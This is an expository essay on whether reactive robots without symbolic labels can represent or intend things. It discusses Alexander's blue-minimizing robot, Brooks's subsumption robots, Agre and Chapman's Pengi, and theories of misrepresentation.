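# Can a reactive agent without symbols for objects have representations or intentions?

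## Reactive controllers, representations and intentions

A reactive agent is a robot or control device that chooses its next movement by applying a simple rule to its current sensor readings. One example is a robot lawnmower that backs off and turns whenever its bumper touches something. It has no map of the garden and no internal name for the tree it has just hit. People still say that the mower *thinks* it has reached the edge or *wants* to get to the other side of the lawn. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and roboticists disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true. Part of the disagreement is about representation, or whether anything inside the machine stands for something in the world and so could be right or wrong about it. The rest is about intention, or whether the machine can mean to do what it does.

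On most theories of mind, a person planning a holiday has representations and intentions, and a stone rolling downhill has neither. Theories differ about reactive agents, which fall between these cases. The disagreement can't be due to unknown mechanisms, because an engineer can list every part of such an agent. The question has also mattered to roboticists since the 1980s, when Rodney Brooks began building mobile robots at MIT that had no central model of the world.

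### Three robots

A 2011 blog post by Scott Alexander, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, provides a convenient test case, here called Robot A. The robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. It moves forward a set distance, then sweeps the camera round while averaging the colour values of the pixels in the image. If the blue component passes a threshold, it stops, fires the laser at the blue part of the scene, and carries on. Its program does nothing else.

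Anyone watching Robot A would say that it destroys blue things. Alexander put it in two situations that cast doubt on this description. In one, the robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object in the air five metres in front of the projector. As the camera passes over the projector, the blue value stays low and nothing happens. When the camera reaches the hologram, the value passes the threshold and the laser fires harmlessly through the image. This happens on every visit. Alexander adds that it would happen even if the robot had a side module with human-level intelligence that understood holograms perfectly, because the code that fires the laser would be the same.

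In the other situation, someone fits a lens over the camera that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. Robot A does nothing to stop this unless the person is wearing blue, and it makes no correction afterwards, so it now fires at yellow things. Alexander used the two cases to argue about the robot's goals, but they also raise a question about representation, which is whether the robot has got anything wrong.

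Robots B and C are variants made up for this discussion, not Alexander's, and each adds a little memory. Robot B has Robot A's rule plus a one-bit switch. The switch turns on when the camera registers blue and stays on for ten seconds after the blue has left the image. While it is on, it holds the steering toward the side where the blue was. The side is stored in the position of the steering, not in the switch. If a blue ball rolls behind a cupboard on the left, Robot A carries on as though the ball had never been there, but Robot B keeps turning left.

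Robot C has the switch too, and it also keeps a running total of the distance and direction its wheels have carried it. From this total it works out the direction and distance back to its charging station. Suppose it leaves the station and drives three metres east and then four metres north. By this total, the station is now five metres away, roughly south-west. When the battery runs low, the robot drives that way, even though its sensors do not detect the station from where it starts. If somebody picks the robot up before it heads back and sets it down two metres further east, the total does not change, so the robot drives the same five metres and stops two metres east of the station.

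### Memory, states and names

An engineer could write Robot A's rule as *a* = *f*(*o*), where the action *a* is a fixed function of the present observation *o* alone. (The program also keeps its place in the cycle of moving and sweeping, but this stores nothing about what the camera has registered.) This is a *reactive controller* in the strictest sense. The term also covers devices whose action depends on the observation and a very small internal state *s*, so that *a* = *f*(*o*, *s*), with a second rule, *s′* = *g*(*o*, *s*), that updates the state for the next moment. In Robot B, *s* is one bit. Robot C is a borderline case because its state, though only a few numbers, sums up every movement since the robot left its station.

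An *internal state* is anything inside a controller that persists from one moment to the next and affects what the controller does. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, use the term neutrally, for states that may or may not be representations. A neutral term is useful because nobody doubts that Robot C contains a running total, but people disagree about whether that total is a representation. Robot A is a harder case because it has only a signal that the blue value is over the threshold, which lasts from the camera reading to the shot. Excluding such a brief signal by definition would decide without argument that Robot A has no representations.

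The traditional design in artificial intelligence is quite different. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a planning program for a robot that moves about and pushes boxes. The program models the world as a set of logical formulas. ATR(a) means that the robot is at location a, and AT(B, b) means that box B is at location b. Later planners of the same type often work on toy blocks, where a typical statement is ON(BLOCK1, TABLE), meaning that block 1 is on the table. *Prodigy*, Stone's lecture slides on one such planner, includes a blocks example with (On B Table) and (Clear A).

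In STRIPS the goal is a formula too. "Get boxes B and C to location a" becomes AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a). Each action has a description listing what must be true beforehand, which formulas to delete and which to add. For example, pushing an object from m to n requires that the robot and the object both be at m. The planner then deletes the two formulas that put them at m and adds two that put them at n. To find a plan, the program tries to prove the goal from the formulas it has. Where the proof gets stuck, it looks for an action whose effects would let the proof continue. The program can do all this before the robot moves. Fikes and Nilsson distinguished the operators, which change formulas, from the routines that move the robot.

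The letter B in those formulas is a *symbolic label*, an internal token that stands for one particular object, or one kind of object, wherever it occurs in the system's processing. The same token appears in the stored fact, the goal and the plan. Robots A, B and C have nothing like it. If Robot A fires at one blue ball and a minute later at an identical one, the signal is the same both times, and nothing in the machine registers whether there were two balls or one. Robot C comes closer because its total concerns one particular place, but it has no token for the station that it could use in other calculations. If somebody moves the station, the total still gives the way to the old spot.

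The planner's symbols are not enough to show that it, unlike the robots, represents the world. B stands for a certain box at least partly because the programmers decided that it should, much as a red octagon at a junction means "stop" because people have agreed that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this derived meaning. Theories of mental content try to explain underived meaning, which a thought has without relying on convention. A machine might have many labels and still lack underived meaning, so it is possible that a reactive agent could have such meaning even though it has no labels.

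### Why correlation is too cheap a test

A *representation* is an internal state that is about something and can be correct or incorrect about it. Its *content* is how it presents the world as being or, if the state works more like a command, what it directs the system to bring about. The dispute is over what else a state needs to count as a representation.

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever it varies with. Robot A's signal comes on when blue is in front of the camera, so it represents blue. Many scientists use the word this way, and Baker and colleagues treat this as the broadest of three uses. On a narrower use, the information a state carries must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the rest of the system could use. On the narrowest, the system must actually use the information. Baker and colleagues do not all accept one definition themselves,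 and they decline to call the narrower uses more correct because each use suits a different kind of research. Someone who studies the mathematical properties of a neural network's inner layers may need only the broadest.

The broad use, however, is far too permissive as an account of aboutness. Smoke varies with fire, the number of rings in a stump with the tree's age, and a person's heart rate with their excitement, but nobody thinks that smoke has a view about fire. Correlation is also symmetric, so the fire would represent the smoke as well.

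The worse problem is that correlation leaves no room for mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories, Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has it, so it can be false. Fred Dretske, a philosopher who based a theory of content on information, made the point precise. According to the encyclopedia's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state of type R indicates a condition C, in Dretske's sense, only if C obtains and the probability of C, given R and certain background conditions, is one. "Misindication" is therefore impossible, although misrepresentation plainly happens.

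A crude causal theory does no better than a correlational one. Joan sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. If a belief represents whatever causes it, her belief means "a cat or a small fox", because the fox is among its causes, and Joan is right after all. The theory leaves no room for error, since whatever causes a would-be mistake becomes part of the belief's content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that comes from Jerry Fodor.

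Robot A in the hologram room is a physical example of the disjunction problem. If the content of its signal is *there is a blue object over there*, the signal is false. If the content is *blue light is coming from over there*, the signal is true, although the shot is useless. If the content is *there is a blue object or a hologram of one over there*, the signal is also true. The robot behaves the same way on all three readings, so we can't decide between them by watching it in that room.

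The lens poses an even greater problem for the correlation test. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches to the left for something on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are, yet their inner states carry just as much information about the scene as those of someone without the glasses. Similarly, Robot A's signal tracks yellow under the lens as reliably as it used to track blue. If correlation alone determines what the signal represents, the robot has made no error and now represents yellow. Calling the signal mistaken requires a reason to hold that it still represents blue.

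Cases like these explain why, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on teleological theories, a capacity for misrepresentation is "often regarded as essential for genuine representation". *Misrepresentation* means being wrong, not just breaking down or having an unusual cause. If Robot A's laser burns out, the robot has broken down, but nothing in it is false. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin fails at its function without being mistaken about anything. If a stray voltage trips the blue signal in an empty room, the signal has an unusual cause, but it is false only if it was about blue in the first place.

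The three robots differ by that standard. If somebody carries Robot C two metres, it is hard to describe its running total without saying that it is off by two metres. Robot B is a less clear case. If the ball behind the cupboard leaves by another door after three seconds, the robot keeps turning for seven more, and we can say either that the switch is wrong about the ball or just that it has not timed out yet.

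### Needing, having and intending

Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean aboutness in general. The term comes from medieval Latin by way of Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century, and its root, *tendere*, suggests a mind aimed at things. An *intention* is the more specific state of being set on doing something, and it guides what an agent does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, beliefs, hopes and intentions all have intentionality, but intentions play a distinctive part in producing action. Robot C's total, like a map, might be about the way home without being an intention.

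The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes between intending to do something later, acting with a further intention, and acting intentionally. A reviewer may intend to write a review before she has opened the book. When she starts typing, she does so with the further intention of producing an opening sentence. She also types intentionally, which she would not be doing if her elbow had slipped onto the keys. Philosophers disagree over which of these explains the others.

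People often confuse three questions about a device such as Robot A: whether it needs representations to do its job, whether it has any, and whether it intends anything. The answers can differ. What a device needs depends on its task and on what its sensors supply, and a mathematician can prove things about that without examining the device's internals. Robot A can shoot at whatever is in view without memory, while Robot C needs some source of information about the way home when the station is out of range. But a proof that a task requires memory does not show that the memory is about anything, because a state can be indispensable and still be incapable of being false. A device might also have a representation it does not need. An engineer could install an accurate map of the room in Robot A that no part of the program ever reads, though whether that counts as a representation may depend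 on whom one asks, as Baker and colleagues remark of unused states generally.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories distinguishes what gives a state any content at all from what gives it one particular content rather than another. Someone could be confident that Robot A's signal is about something without knowing how to decide whether it is about blue objects or blue light.

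On one view, an intention is a special kind of representation that guides and controls what it represents. If that is right, a device with no representations has no intentions. Michael Thompson, following Elizabeth Anscombe, denies that intending is a mental state. He thinks it is a way of already being in the process of completing an intentional action. On his account, showing that Robot A represents nothing would not by itself settle whether it intends to hit what it shoots at.

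## Brooks's case for robots without representation

By the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks had come to think that robots should do without the kind of model that STRIPS relied on. He argued for this in *Intelligence without representation*, finished in 1987 and published in 1991, and supported the argument with robots that moved around MIT's offices and laboratories while people walked past them. His claim was narrower than the paper's title, which suggests that nothing inside these robots represented anything.

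### Who does the abstraction

A textbook problem in artificial intelligence involved a monkey, a box and some bananas hanging out of reach. A program received a short list of facts and searched for a series of moves that would get the monkey to the bananas. Brooks complained that the researchers had done the difficult part themselves and left the program little but the search. They had decided that the box mattered and the colour of the walls did not, and had written down only the facts the program would need. An animal in a real room has to work out what is relevant from light and sound, and Brooks thought this kind of abstraction was the essence of intelligence.

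No single description would serve every purpose. Brooks (1990) pointed out in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that a list of boxes, bananas and what is above what may be enough for reaching the bananas, but it doesn't help in deciding whether they are rotten.

Robots that had to build their own descriptions of the world did not do well. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) reviewed Shakey, the robot for which Fikes and Nilsson developed STRIPS, along with the Stanford Cart and Hilare. All three sensed the world, built a model of it, made a plan inside the model and tried to carry it out. They were extremely slow, even with powerful computers and specially prepared surroundings, and they spent much of their computing time on perception and modelling. Their surroundings also hardly changed. During Shakey's experiments somebody would secretly move a block, but usually only once in a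 run of many hours. The only thing that changed around the Cart was the angle of the sun, and the moving shadows disrupted its estimate of its position.

Brooks also argued from evolution that moving and sensing are probably harder to produce than language and reasoning, because they took far longer to evolve. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He acknowledged that the dates could also mean that symbols sped up evolution, in which case researchers should start with symbols. He answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own, so his evolutionary argument depends on the robots' performance.

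Brooks pointed out that an insect can fly and navigate with "just a hundred thousand neurons", and he thought it could not be doing complex symbolic mathematics with them. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* reproduces the remark.

### Dividing a robot by activity

Engineers usually divided a robot's controller by function into a chain of parts, from perception through modelling and planning to motor control. Each part passed information to the next, so the robot could do nothing until every part existed, and changing one part could force changes in its neighbours.

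Brooks divided the controller by activity. One layer avoids obstacles, another wanders and another explores, and each has its own path from sensors to motors. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), he named this design the *subsumption architecture*, because a higher layer can take over, or subsume, the role of a lower one. He would build the bottom layer first, debug it thoroughly and then never alter it. If a higher layer failed to produce a result in time, the robot would still behave sensibly, though less cleverly.

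Each layer takes what it needs from the sensors when it needs it, instead of consulting a shared model of the room. Brooks's slogan for this was "the world is its own best model". A stored map goes out of date when someone moves a chair, and it includes only what the mapmaker put in. A robot can avoid both problems by looking at the room again, as long as it senses the right things often enough.

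*Intelligence without representation* makes two main claims, which Brooks labelled C and H. Conclusion C, his interpretation of his own experiments, is that explicit representations and models of the world get in the way at the level of very simple intelligence, and it is better to use the world as its own model. Hypothesis H is that representation is the wrong unit of abstraction for building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems. H went well beyond the experiments, since Brooks believed that his approach could eventually account for human intelligence as well.

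### Allen, layer by layer

Brooks's first robot of this type, Allen, was about 17 inches across and carried a ring of twelve sonars. Each sonar measured distance by sending out a pulse of sound and timing the echo, so once a second Allen had twelve distances, one for each direction. Most of the computing ran on a separate machine that communicated with the robot by radio.

The bottom layer keeps Allen from hitting things. It treats whatever each sonar detects as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that falls off as the square of the distance. If sonar *i* points in direction **u**ᵢ and measures a distance *r*ᵢ, the total is

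**F** = −*k* Σ **u**ᵢ / *r*ᵢ²

where *k* is a constant. Suppose there is one obstacle a metre ahead and another two metres to the left. The first pushes four times as hard as the second, so the total points backwards and slightly to the right. If the total is large enough, the robot turns and moves that way. A separate reflex halts it if anything is directly in front while it is rolling forward. With only this layer running, Allen would find a large empty space and sit there until somebody approached. Two people together could herd it through a doorway or between rows of disk drives.

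The second layer makes Allen wander. About every ten seconds, it generates a random heading and adds it to the repulsive force as another vector. Allen then moves in roughly that direction while steering around obstacles.

The third layer makes the robot explore by finding a distant place, suppressing the random wandering and sending the robot towards it. The lower layers still steer the robot around obstacles, including people, so the third layer checks how far the wheels have carried the robot and corrects the heading.

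Brooks built each layer from *finite state machines*. A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and it moves to another when a message arrives, a timer runs out or a test gives a certain result. Brooks "augmented" his with timers and a little storage. For example, a machine called Avoid waits until it has received both a force and a heading. It adds them, stores the result and checks whether the result is large enough to act on. If so, it sends a command towards the motors. Either way, it goes back to waiting. Every machine Brooks had written by 1986 needed fewer than sixteen states.

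The machines send one another messages along fixed wires. Nothing confirms that a message has arrived, and a new message replaces any old one that the receiver has not yet read. Higher layers intervene through *inhibition*, in which a signal blocks another machine's output for a short time, or *suppression*, in which a signal blocks a machine's usual input and takes its place. When Allen is wandering, Avoid's command suppresses the bottom layer's command to the machine that turns the robot. That machine works the same way with either command, because the message does not indicate where it came from.

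In Brooks's later version of the system, each suppressing message lasted for only two clock ticks of about 0.04 seconds each. A higher layer therefore had to keep sending messages to stay in control, and as soon as it stopped, the lower layer's commands got through again.

### Herbert and the drink cans

Jonathan Connell, a member of Brooks's laboratory, took the approach further with Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices, took empty drink cans from people's desks and carried them back to its starting point. Its design allowed no internal state to last longer than three seconds, a limit that would rule out even Robot B, with its ten-second switch. The modules that produced its behaviour sent no messages to one another. Each read the sensors and sent commands to a network that settled conflicts by fixed priorities.

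Herbert's modules coordinated through the world instead. A laser system looked for shapes like drink cans and drove the robot until its arm was in front of one, but it did not signal to the arm that a can was there. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and started to move the arm when the wheels stopped. The arm then searched for the can with its own sensors and placed its two fingers on either side of it. When the can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed. If a person put a can between the fingers, the hand grasped it and the arm retracted in the same way.

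Herbert could find its way back without a memory of its route. It navigated by rules such as turning left after going through a door southbound, using a compass for direction. The distance between its fingers determined which rules applied. The robot followed one set when its hand was empty and another when it held a can, and the second set usually led it back the way it had come. Herbert did not need an internal record of whether it was on its way out or back, because it could sense whether it was holding a can.

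Brooks reported that the robot Herbert had completed tens of trials of finding cans, more than a hundred successful pick-ups and many hours of reliable navigation. Herbert did the whole errand only once, in "one finale", so there is much less evidence for the complete task than for its parts. Brooks blamed the hardware, whose chips worked loose about every fifteen minutes.

Herbert appeared to plan paths and build maps but did neither, which is a good reason not to infer complicated internal structure from complicated behaviour. Herbert may still have had representations, however. While the laser system was lining the robot up with a can, some internal state varied with the can's position, and the questions about Robot A's blue signal apply to that state too.

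### What Brooks denied

Brooks said that his robots used no tokens that one could attach a meaning to. One machine passes a number to another, and an observer can interpret the number only by looking at the states of both machines. The letter B in STRIPS does not depend on its context in this way, but a signal can depend on its context and still mean something. The number 40 beside a road may be a speed limit or the distance to the next town, and if it is a distance, it can also be wrong.

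Brooks's group wrote a program that let a robot follow moving objects without labelling them. One visual process tracked a moving blob in the camera image but often lost it. Another detected motion, but its output was very noisy. The robot switched between them whenever one failed, and so reliably followed a black rubbish bin on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a grey notebook dragged across a grey carpet. No part of the program identified the object or registered that it was the same one as before.

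He also denied that the robots used variables. He meant variables of the kind found in a planner, such as the blanks in the STRIPS action for pushing, which the program has to fill with particular labels. His 1986 description of Allen does give each machine "instance variables" that can hold data structures, but Avoid's single instance variable only stores the latest force. The machine never has to determine which object the variable refers to.

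There was no central model either, and no explicit list of goals from which a process chose what to do next. Each layer's purpose was implicit in how it worked. The bottom layer, for example, kept Allen away from obstacles but contained no statement that collisions should be avoided.

Brooks wrote that an "extremist" might say the robots had implicit representations. With a suitable mapping from a robot's complete state to some other domain, one could treat its numbers and connections as encoding facts about that domain. Brooks accepted this but was not happy to call the states representations, because they differed from standard representations in too many ways. They involved no variables to fill in, no rules to select by matching patterns and no choices to make. The state of the world largely determined what the robot did.

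Brooks was right that the mere possibility of mapping a robot's states onto the world doesn't make them representations. With enough ingenuity, one can map the states of almost anything onto almost anything else, so this test is even weaker than correlation. But he denied that his robots had representations because their states differed from the data structures that were standard in artificial intelligence at the time. That difference shows that Allen did not work like a planner, but a state with no variables or pattern matching might still be about something and misrepresent it.

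### The map and the running total inside Allen

Allen contained at least two states that raise this problem. One is the output of the machine that handled the sonars. It filtered out invalid readings and produced what Brooks, in the 1986 paper, called a robot-centred map of obstacles. The map gave the direction and distance of whatever the sonars had detected, and fresh readings soon replaced it. Sonar can overestimate distance, because a beam can glance off one wall and come back from another, which delays the echo. In Brooks's account, faulty readings could make the robot choose a destination on the far side of a wall. It drove until the attraction of the destination roughly balanced the repulsion of the wall, then stood still until another machine detected that it was idle and started a new search.

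It is natural to say that the map was wrong about where there was open space, but one can also say only that an echo took an unusual path and the motors responded as they normally would. Both descriptions seem reasonable because the map was so short-lived and so closely tied to the sensors.

The other state is more of a problem for Brooks. When the exploring layer chose a destination, it set an angle to turn and a distance to travel as the goal. A machine called Integrate added up the robot's movements from then on, and another called Pathplan compared the total with the goal. Pathplan sent a corrected heading if Allen had swerved around someone, and stopped when the total was close enough to the goal.

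Integrate's total is much like the one in Robot C, but it measures progress towards a destination instead of the way home. It persists while the sonar readings come and go. It depends on the wheels, so it can be wrong if they slip. If the goal is five metres away and the robot covers only four and a half metres while Integrate adds up five, Pathplan stops the robot half a metre short, and nothing in the robot detects the difference. Brooks noted that the robot is "unaware of control errors due to wheel slippage".

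Pathplan also makes Brooks's denial of explicit goals look too strong, because it received what the 1986 paper calls a "goal specification" and acted to reduce the difference between that and the running total. Brooks could fairly answer that no central process had weighed this goal against others, and that Pathplan was the same sort of simple machine as the rest. He made much the same point in 1991, when he called Allen's top layer "non-reactive" but said it had needed no centralisation or explicit representations. But this answer is about how the parts were organised, and it leaves open whether the angle and distance stood for a place.

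Brooks did not always avoid the word "representation". In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* he described the repulsive forces in Allen's bottom layer as its "internal representation". One loose phrase is weak evidence, but it suggests he did not object to the word when no central model was involved.

### Toto's map and Brooks's reply

Maja Mataric used the same architecture to give the robot Toto a map that was more than a passing signal, in work she reported between 1990 and 1992. Toto carried twelve sonars and a compass. As it followed the walls of an office, one set of machines recognised landmarks such as walls, corridors and areas of clutter. When they detected a new landmark, an unused group of machines assigned itself to that place and formed links to the groups for neighbouring places. These groups were the nodes of a map of the building.

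To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button, which excited the node for the destination. The excitation spread from node to node along the links, adding up the length of the path. When it reached the node for the robot's present location, it supplied a direction to travel, and the same thing happened at each new landmark. The nodes also predicted which landmark should come next and compared the prediction with what the robot detected. Mataric later added machines that let Toto find its place on the map again after getting lost.

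A node in this map comes close to being a symbolic label, because it stands for one particular place both when Toto locates itself and when it finds a route. But other processes can't copy the node into a formula or combine it with other labels, as they can with the B in STRIPS. The node stays in its place in the network and does part of the computing itself. Brooks readily called such nodes representations, though "non-manipulable" ones. If builders blocked a corridor overnight, Toto's map would be wrong about the building, just as a paper map would.

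By 1991 critics had taken Brooks to be advocating no representation at all, a criticism he called "invalid" in *Intelligence Without Reason*. His earlier paper had already said that individual layers extract the aspects of the world that are relevant to them, and he had always allowed for partial models of this sort. He rejected traditional representations and explicit representations of goals. He now restated the earlier paper's thesis as the claim that intelligent behaviour does not require "explicit manipulable internal representations". He said Toto showed that a robot could have expectations, plans and goals without central, manipulable or symbolic representations.

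The reply is fair to the text of the earlier paper, but it makes the position much less radical than hypothesis H sounds. Brooks had objected to a certain format and to keeping everything in one place, but he was not sceptical about meaning as such. He thought a machine's internal processes could get their meaning only from a physical connection to the world, and in 1990 he wrote that an intelligent system needs to have "its representations grounded in the physical world". This is close to a theory of how a robot's states could come to be about things.

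Brooks also used evidence from neuropsychology to argue that the brain doesn't keep all its knowledge in a single store. A patient, TOB, could talk sensibly about dolphins when he saw a picture of one, but when somebody asked him aloud what a dolphin was, he thought it was a fish or a bird. The case doesn't show that the brain manages without representations, because TOB still knew a good deal about dolphins.

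Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, concluded that the distinctive part of Brooks's proposal is the rejection of central control, and that Brooks's systems have "as much or as little representation" as traditional ones. He is right about central control. His second conclusion is harder to accept, because Allen had nothing that worked like a planner's labels. But if a representation only has to be about something and capable of being wrong about it, Integrate's total has as good a claim to be one as many of the planner's formulas.

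### How much the robots prove

One machine that performs a task without a certain component is enough to show that the task does not require it. Allen avoided moving people, Herbert picked up cans and Toto found its way between landmarks, all without a central symbolic model, so none of those tasks requires one.

Conclusion C makes the stronger claim that explicit models get in the way. Brooks's main evidence was that his first robot, Allen, did better than the Cart at comparable tasks with much less computation. But the two robots had different sensors as well as different controllers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having a model. Brooks also remarked that Shakey could not have done what Allen did, but Allen could not have done what Shakey did either, because it had no way of working out how to get three boxes to the same place.

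Hypothesis H depends on what happens as tasks become more complex. In 1986 Brooks listed eight levels of competence for a mobile robot. The lowest three were avoiding objects, wandering and exploring, and Allen only partly reached the third. The higher levels included building maps, noticing changes, reasoning about identifiable objects and making plans to change the world. He wrote at the time that mapmaking was of "crucial importance". Toto later reached that level by acquiring a map. In 1991 Brooks accepted that nobody could yet say whether his approach or the symbolic approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems.

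Brooks's critics thought his approach would work only up to a point. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) accepted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that theories of perception, learning and control need representations. Others who were sympathetic to Brooks tried to keep a limited kind of representation, notably Philip Agre and David Chapman, whose game-playing program identified things by their current role. The neural networks that now control many robots raise the question in a new form, because they learn their internal states from data and no engineer decides in advance whether those states will include a model of the world.

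Brooks's case is strongest as advice about how to build a robot. An engineer could follow all of it, leaving out the central model, the labels and the planner, and still hold that Allen's running total was false whenever the robot's wheels slipped.

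## Referring to things by their role instead of by name

Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote their theses at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory while Brooks was building his robots there. They agreed with him that an agent should look at the world instead of consulting a model of it, but they kept the word "representation" and changed what it required. They held that an agent can represent the cup on its desk without a label for that cup.

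### The cup I am drinking from

In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) called referring to things by their role *deictic representation*. Linguists use "deictic" for words such as "this", "here" and "my", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. A deictic representation picks out a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing. One of Agre's examples was the-cup-I-am-drinking-from. A planner would use a label such as CUP-37, which stands for the same cup no matter who has it or what they are doing with it.

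Agre called the-cup-I-am-drinking-from an *entity*. He called something that may be true of it, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty, an *aspect*. The hyphenated names are only for people discussing the agent. The agent itself might have a single wire that carries a signal when the cup is empty. In Agre's view, a routine connects the wire to the cup by keeping the agent and the cup in contact. His own routine was to keep his cup on a coaster a little to his left, look at it as he reached for it, and put it back in the same place.

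He objected to labels mainly because they force an agent to make distinctions that don't matter. If your roommate finishes the corn flakes at night and opens a new box, an agent with labels has to work out that breakfast is coming from CFB-137, not CFB-136. It also needs a label for every coathanger in the wardrobe. Having the label doesn't help with the difficult part, which may be telling which of two water glasses at a dinner table is yours.

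Planners use variables to make their knowledge general. A planner might have a rule to refill *x* if *x* is an empty cup, and set *x* to CUP-37 on Monday and CUP-38 on Tuesday. A deictic rule about the-cup-I-am-drinking-from doesn't require this step, because it already applies to whichever cup the agent is using.

### How Pengi plays

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that uses this idea to play the video game Pengo. The player steers a penguin among ice cubes while bees chase it. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking an ice cube into it, and the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking a cube at it. The bees tend to head for the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds, so a detailed plan soon goes out of date.

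Pengi has a visual system and a central system. The visual system offers about twenty operations, such as finding a moving object near a given spot or testing whether the space between two objects is clear. The central system is a network of several hundred logic gates with no memory of its own. At each clock tick, it receives the visual results from that tick and the one before. It then sends new requests to the visual system and a command to move or kick.

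Some of the visual operations place *markers*, which work like fingers kept on parts of the image. Pengi has six, and a marker placed on a moving object moves with it. Agre and Chapman adapted markers from the vision researcher Shimon Ullman, along with the *visual routine*, a series of visual operations used to answer a question about the scene. Pengi's gates select each operation from the latest results rather than from a stored list of steps. In the earlier notation *a* = *f*(*o*, *s*), the gates compute *f*, and *s* is little more than the positions of the markers and the results from the previous tick.

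Agre worked through an example in which Pengi attacks a bee. Marker 0 stays on the penguin throughout the game. Marker 2 shifts from one nearby moving object to another. When it reaches a bee closer to the penguin than the one under marker 1, marker 1 moves to that bee. Marker 1 is therefore nearly always on the bee that Pengi is attacking or running away from.

Pengi tries marker 3 on the nearby ice cubes in turn. A cube is suitable if nothing stands between it and the bee and it is not already sliding. Pengi also rejects a cube if the bee is closer to it than the penguin is and is heading towards it, since the bee might get there first and kick it. Once marker 3 is on a suitable cube, the gates select a move based on the spatial facts. If the penguin is out of line with the cube, it moves into line. If it is in line, it runs towards the cube, and when it is next to the cube, it kicks it.

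Pengi can also do something that looks like planning. When no cube is in line with a bee, it can kick one so that the cube stops against another and ends up in line. The penguin then goes behind the cube and kicks it at the bee. The second kick doesn't depend on any record of the first, so Pengi would make the same kick if a bee had put the cube there.

Agre judged Pengi a little better at the game than he was, so it won occasionally. But the program did not process real images. Its simulated visual system got its answers from the game's internal data, so Pengi is better evidence about what the gates can do with markers than about how a system with a camera could keep markers on bees. Researchers also disputed how much such circuits could do, and Chapman answered an attack by Matthew Ginsberg in *Penguins Can Make Cake*.

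### Which bee is which

A planner playing Pengo might label two bees BEE-34 and BEE-35 and store the position of each. To use a general rule for attacking bees, it would have to set the rule's variable to BEE-34, and then to BEE-35 if it changed targets. Pengi's gates respond to whatever is under marker 1. When the marker moves to another bee, the same gates steer the penguin against that bee instead.

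Agre distinguished marker 1 from a variable whose value is the bee, because a variable is linked to another item inside the machine, whereas a marker is linked to something outside it. The difference is real, but the marker still lets one rule apply to many objects, which is what planners use variables for.

The drawback is that Pengi can't be right or wrong about which bee is which. Suppose somebody pauses the game, swaps two identical bees and starts it again. The planner's memory has one state for BEE-34 on the left and another for BEE-34 on the right, so after the swap it is in the wrong state. Pengi has only one state for both arrangements. Something similar can happen in ordinary play. If Pengi breaks off an attack to deal with another bee and later attacks the first one again, it has no record that this is the same bee.

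Agre knew this and didn't think it mattered much. When somebody asked what Pengi would do if one particular bee were especially dangerous, he suggested picking out a monster in a video game and trying to keep track of it, which he thought was nearly impossible. People usually keep track of similar things by marking them or putting them in a special place. He accepted that proper names are sometimes useful, but thought they belonged to natural language and shouldn't be a basic part of an agent's machinery.

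Agre's answer works for bees and corn flakes, but one of his own stories shows its limits. He was reading a newspaper outdoors and put his coffee mug on it to stop it blowing away. When he lifted the mug to take a sip, the paper started to blow away again. He had failed to connect the mug's two roles. Agre suggested that after such a mistake a person may start to register a new aspect, that the cup he is drinking from is also the paperweight. Somebody who registered this could be mistaken about it, for example if a waiter had switched the mugs. So an agent without labels can be wrong about identity, as long as it has some state that concerns whether two things are the same.

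### An object, or a place and a role

Marker 1 moves with the bee, so it isn't tied to a place. Suppose two bees pass very close and the marker slips from one to the other. Pengi now attacks the second bee, so that bee fits the description "the bee I am attacking". Pengi may lose the game because of the slip, but it is hard to find anything in Pengi that has become false.

Pengi treats the ice cubes differently. After kicking a cube, it keeps a marker on the cube while it slides, then looks along the cube's path to find what it will hit. If the marker slipped onto a neighbouring cube, Pengi would trace the wrong cube's path and might get the collision wrong. Only one cube is the one Pengi has just kicked, whereas any bee can become the one it is attacking, so a role that depends on an object's history gives Pengi a much better claim to be referring to a particular object.

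An instruction can also settle which object is the right one. *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (Chapman, 1990) describes Pengi's successor, Sonja, which plays a dungeon game and takes advice from a person. In one scene, there is an amulet beside Sonja's character and two more inside a room. The adviser tells Sonja to go in and get the amulet. Sonja looks for an amulet in the room, because picking up the one beside its character would not follow the instruction. That amulet is plainly the wrong one, but it is wrong because of what the adviser meant. This raises again the question of derived meaning that came up with the planner's symbols.

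### Visual indexes in people

Human vision may use something like Pengi's markers. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that the visual system has a small number of *visual indexes*, or FINSTs (from "instantiation fingers"), each of which attaches to an object and stays with it as it moves. *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* (Pylyshyn, 2001) explains that an index refers to a thing without putting it in a category, much like the word "this" when someone points.

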